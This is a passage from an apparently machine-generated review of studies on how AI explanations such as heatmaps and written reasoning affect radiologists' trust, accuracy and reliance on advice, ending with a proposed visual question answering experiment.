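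This result differs from that of Kayser and colleagues, whose participants accepted more errors when they received written explanations. The radiologists in Spitzer's study had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, which may have made them more critical. They also received much longer explanations, averaging about 190 words, which gave them more statements to check against the scan. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one would make fewer errors, but its explanations for them might be more convincing.

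### Specialists who keep their first opinion

An explanation can also fail to affect a decision. *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2024) studied 12 British radiographers trained to write reports on X-rays. Each read 18 examinations of the arm, hand or shoulder, first alone, then with Grad-CAM heatmaps, and finally with the AI's classification of normal or abnormal. They said the AI would change their mind in only 2 of 216 decisions, and that it might in another 35.

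The radiographers disagreed completely with 45.8% of the heatmaps on images they considered abnormal, and agreed fully with 22.2%. Yet their majority opinion matched the AI's answer on 26 of the 30 examinations. Their trust correlated more strongly with their agreement with the heatmap (rank correlation 0.58) than with their agreement with the answer (0.37). A badly placed heatmap could therefore make an expert distrust a correct answer.

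Baskerville and colleagues found a similar gap between opinions and decisions. Ten radiologists each used PET-CT scans to stage lung cancer, or judge how far it had spread, in three patients. They gave their own assessment, then received the AI's recommendation and finally an explanation. The explanations were mock-ups based on a radiologist's reports, and the team altered one recommendation for each participant. The radiologists said they would be more willing to adopt an AI system that gave explanations. Six preferred the heatmap to the two other types of explanation, but only one staging changed after an explanation.

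Explanations can lower trust as well. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024) had 20 radiologists look for lung nodules on seven CT scans each, first alone and then with AI. Half of them also received a list of each nodule's features, such as its size and the shape of its edge. This group's trust fell significantly, but they changed their assessments about as often as the others. Two radiologists had written the lists, though the participants believed the AI had. Ewals and colleagues think that trust suffers when such features do not consistently support the AI's estimate that a nodule is cancerous, in which case the loss of trust may have been reasonable.

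In all three studies, readers committed to an opinion before they received any AI output. In *Care to Explain?*, by contrast, physicians looked at the X-ray first but did not have to write down a diagnosis, and in Kayser's study the suggestion came with the image. This difference could help explain why some readers followed the AI readily and others hardly followed it. Committing first may protect a radiologist from bad advice but also reduce the benefit of good advice.

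Nady and colleagues report a much larger benefit from heatmaps. Three radiologists read 912 lung CT images, first without heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. But because the heatmaps always came second, rereading the same images could by itself explain some or all of the improvement. The model's test set also had 912 images, from only 24 patients, and the model got only seven images wrong. If the radiologists read this set, the model rarely gave them wrong advice, so the study barely tested whether they would reject it.

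### The wider record and the missing VQA study

Reviews also find mixed results. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) found 13 studies that measured whether explanations affected clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

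The count covers all of medicine and many kinds of explanation, and it weights small and large effects equally. Jackson and colleagues included only studies with at least 30 participants, which excluded the smaller radiology experiments above. Only two of the 45 studies in their full review took place in real clinical settings.

Many developers never test explanations on radiologists. Pesapane and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of explainable AI for mammography and found none that measured the effect on radiologists or their workflow. Five of the studies offered only examples that looked plausible.

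In radiology VQA, researchers have mostly tested radiologists against the models. In *ReXVQA* (2025), three residents answered questions about 200 chest X-ray cases. The best resident scored 77.3%, and MedGemma scored 83.8%. In the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, three radiologists with six to ten years of experience also answered without seeing any model's output. These comparisons measure accuracy but not whether a radiologist would benefit from the model's explanation.

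In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), NVIDIA and its partners trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write out its reasoning and gave the full text to expert radiologists. The radiologists became more confident and finished their reports sooner, and the text helped them check for errors. But the gains in confidence and speed are ambiguous, because a radiologist who accepts the model's answers too readily will also feel sure and finish early.

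No published study seems to have given radiologists a VQA model's answers with and without its heatmaps or boxes and measured how often the radiologists were right. *Care to Explain?* is a good template because it paired each scan with both right and wrong advice. A VQA version would need a group that receives only the answers, and the test cases should include false "no" answers and comparisons with earlier scans. Another group could receive heatmaps made for a different patient. If that group did as well as the one given the real heatmaps, any benefit from the heatmaps could not have come from what they showed about the patient.
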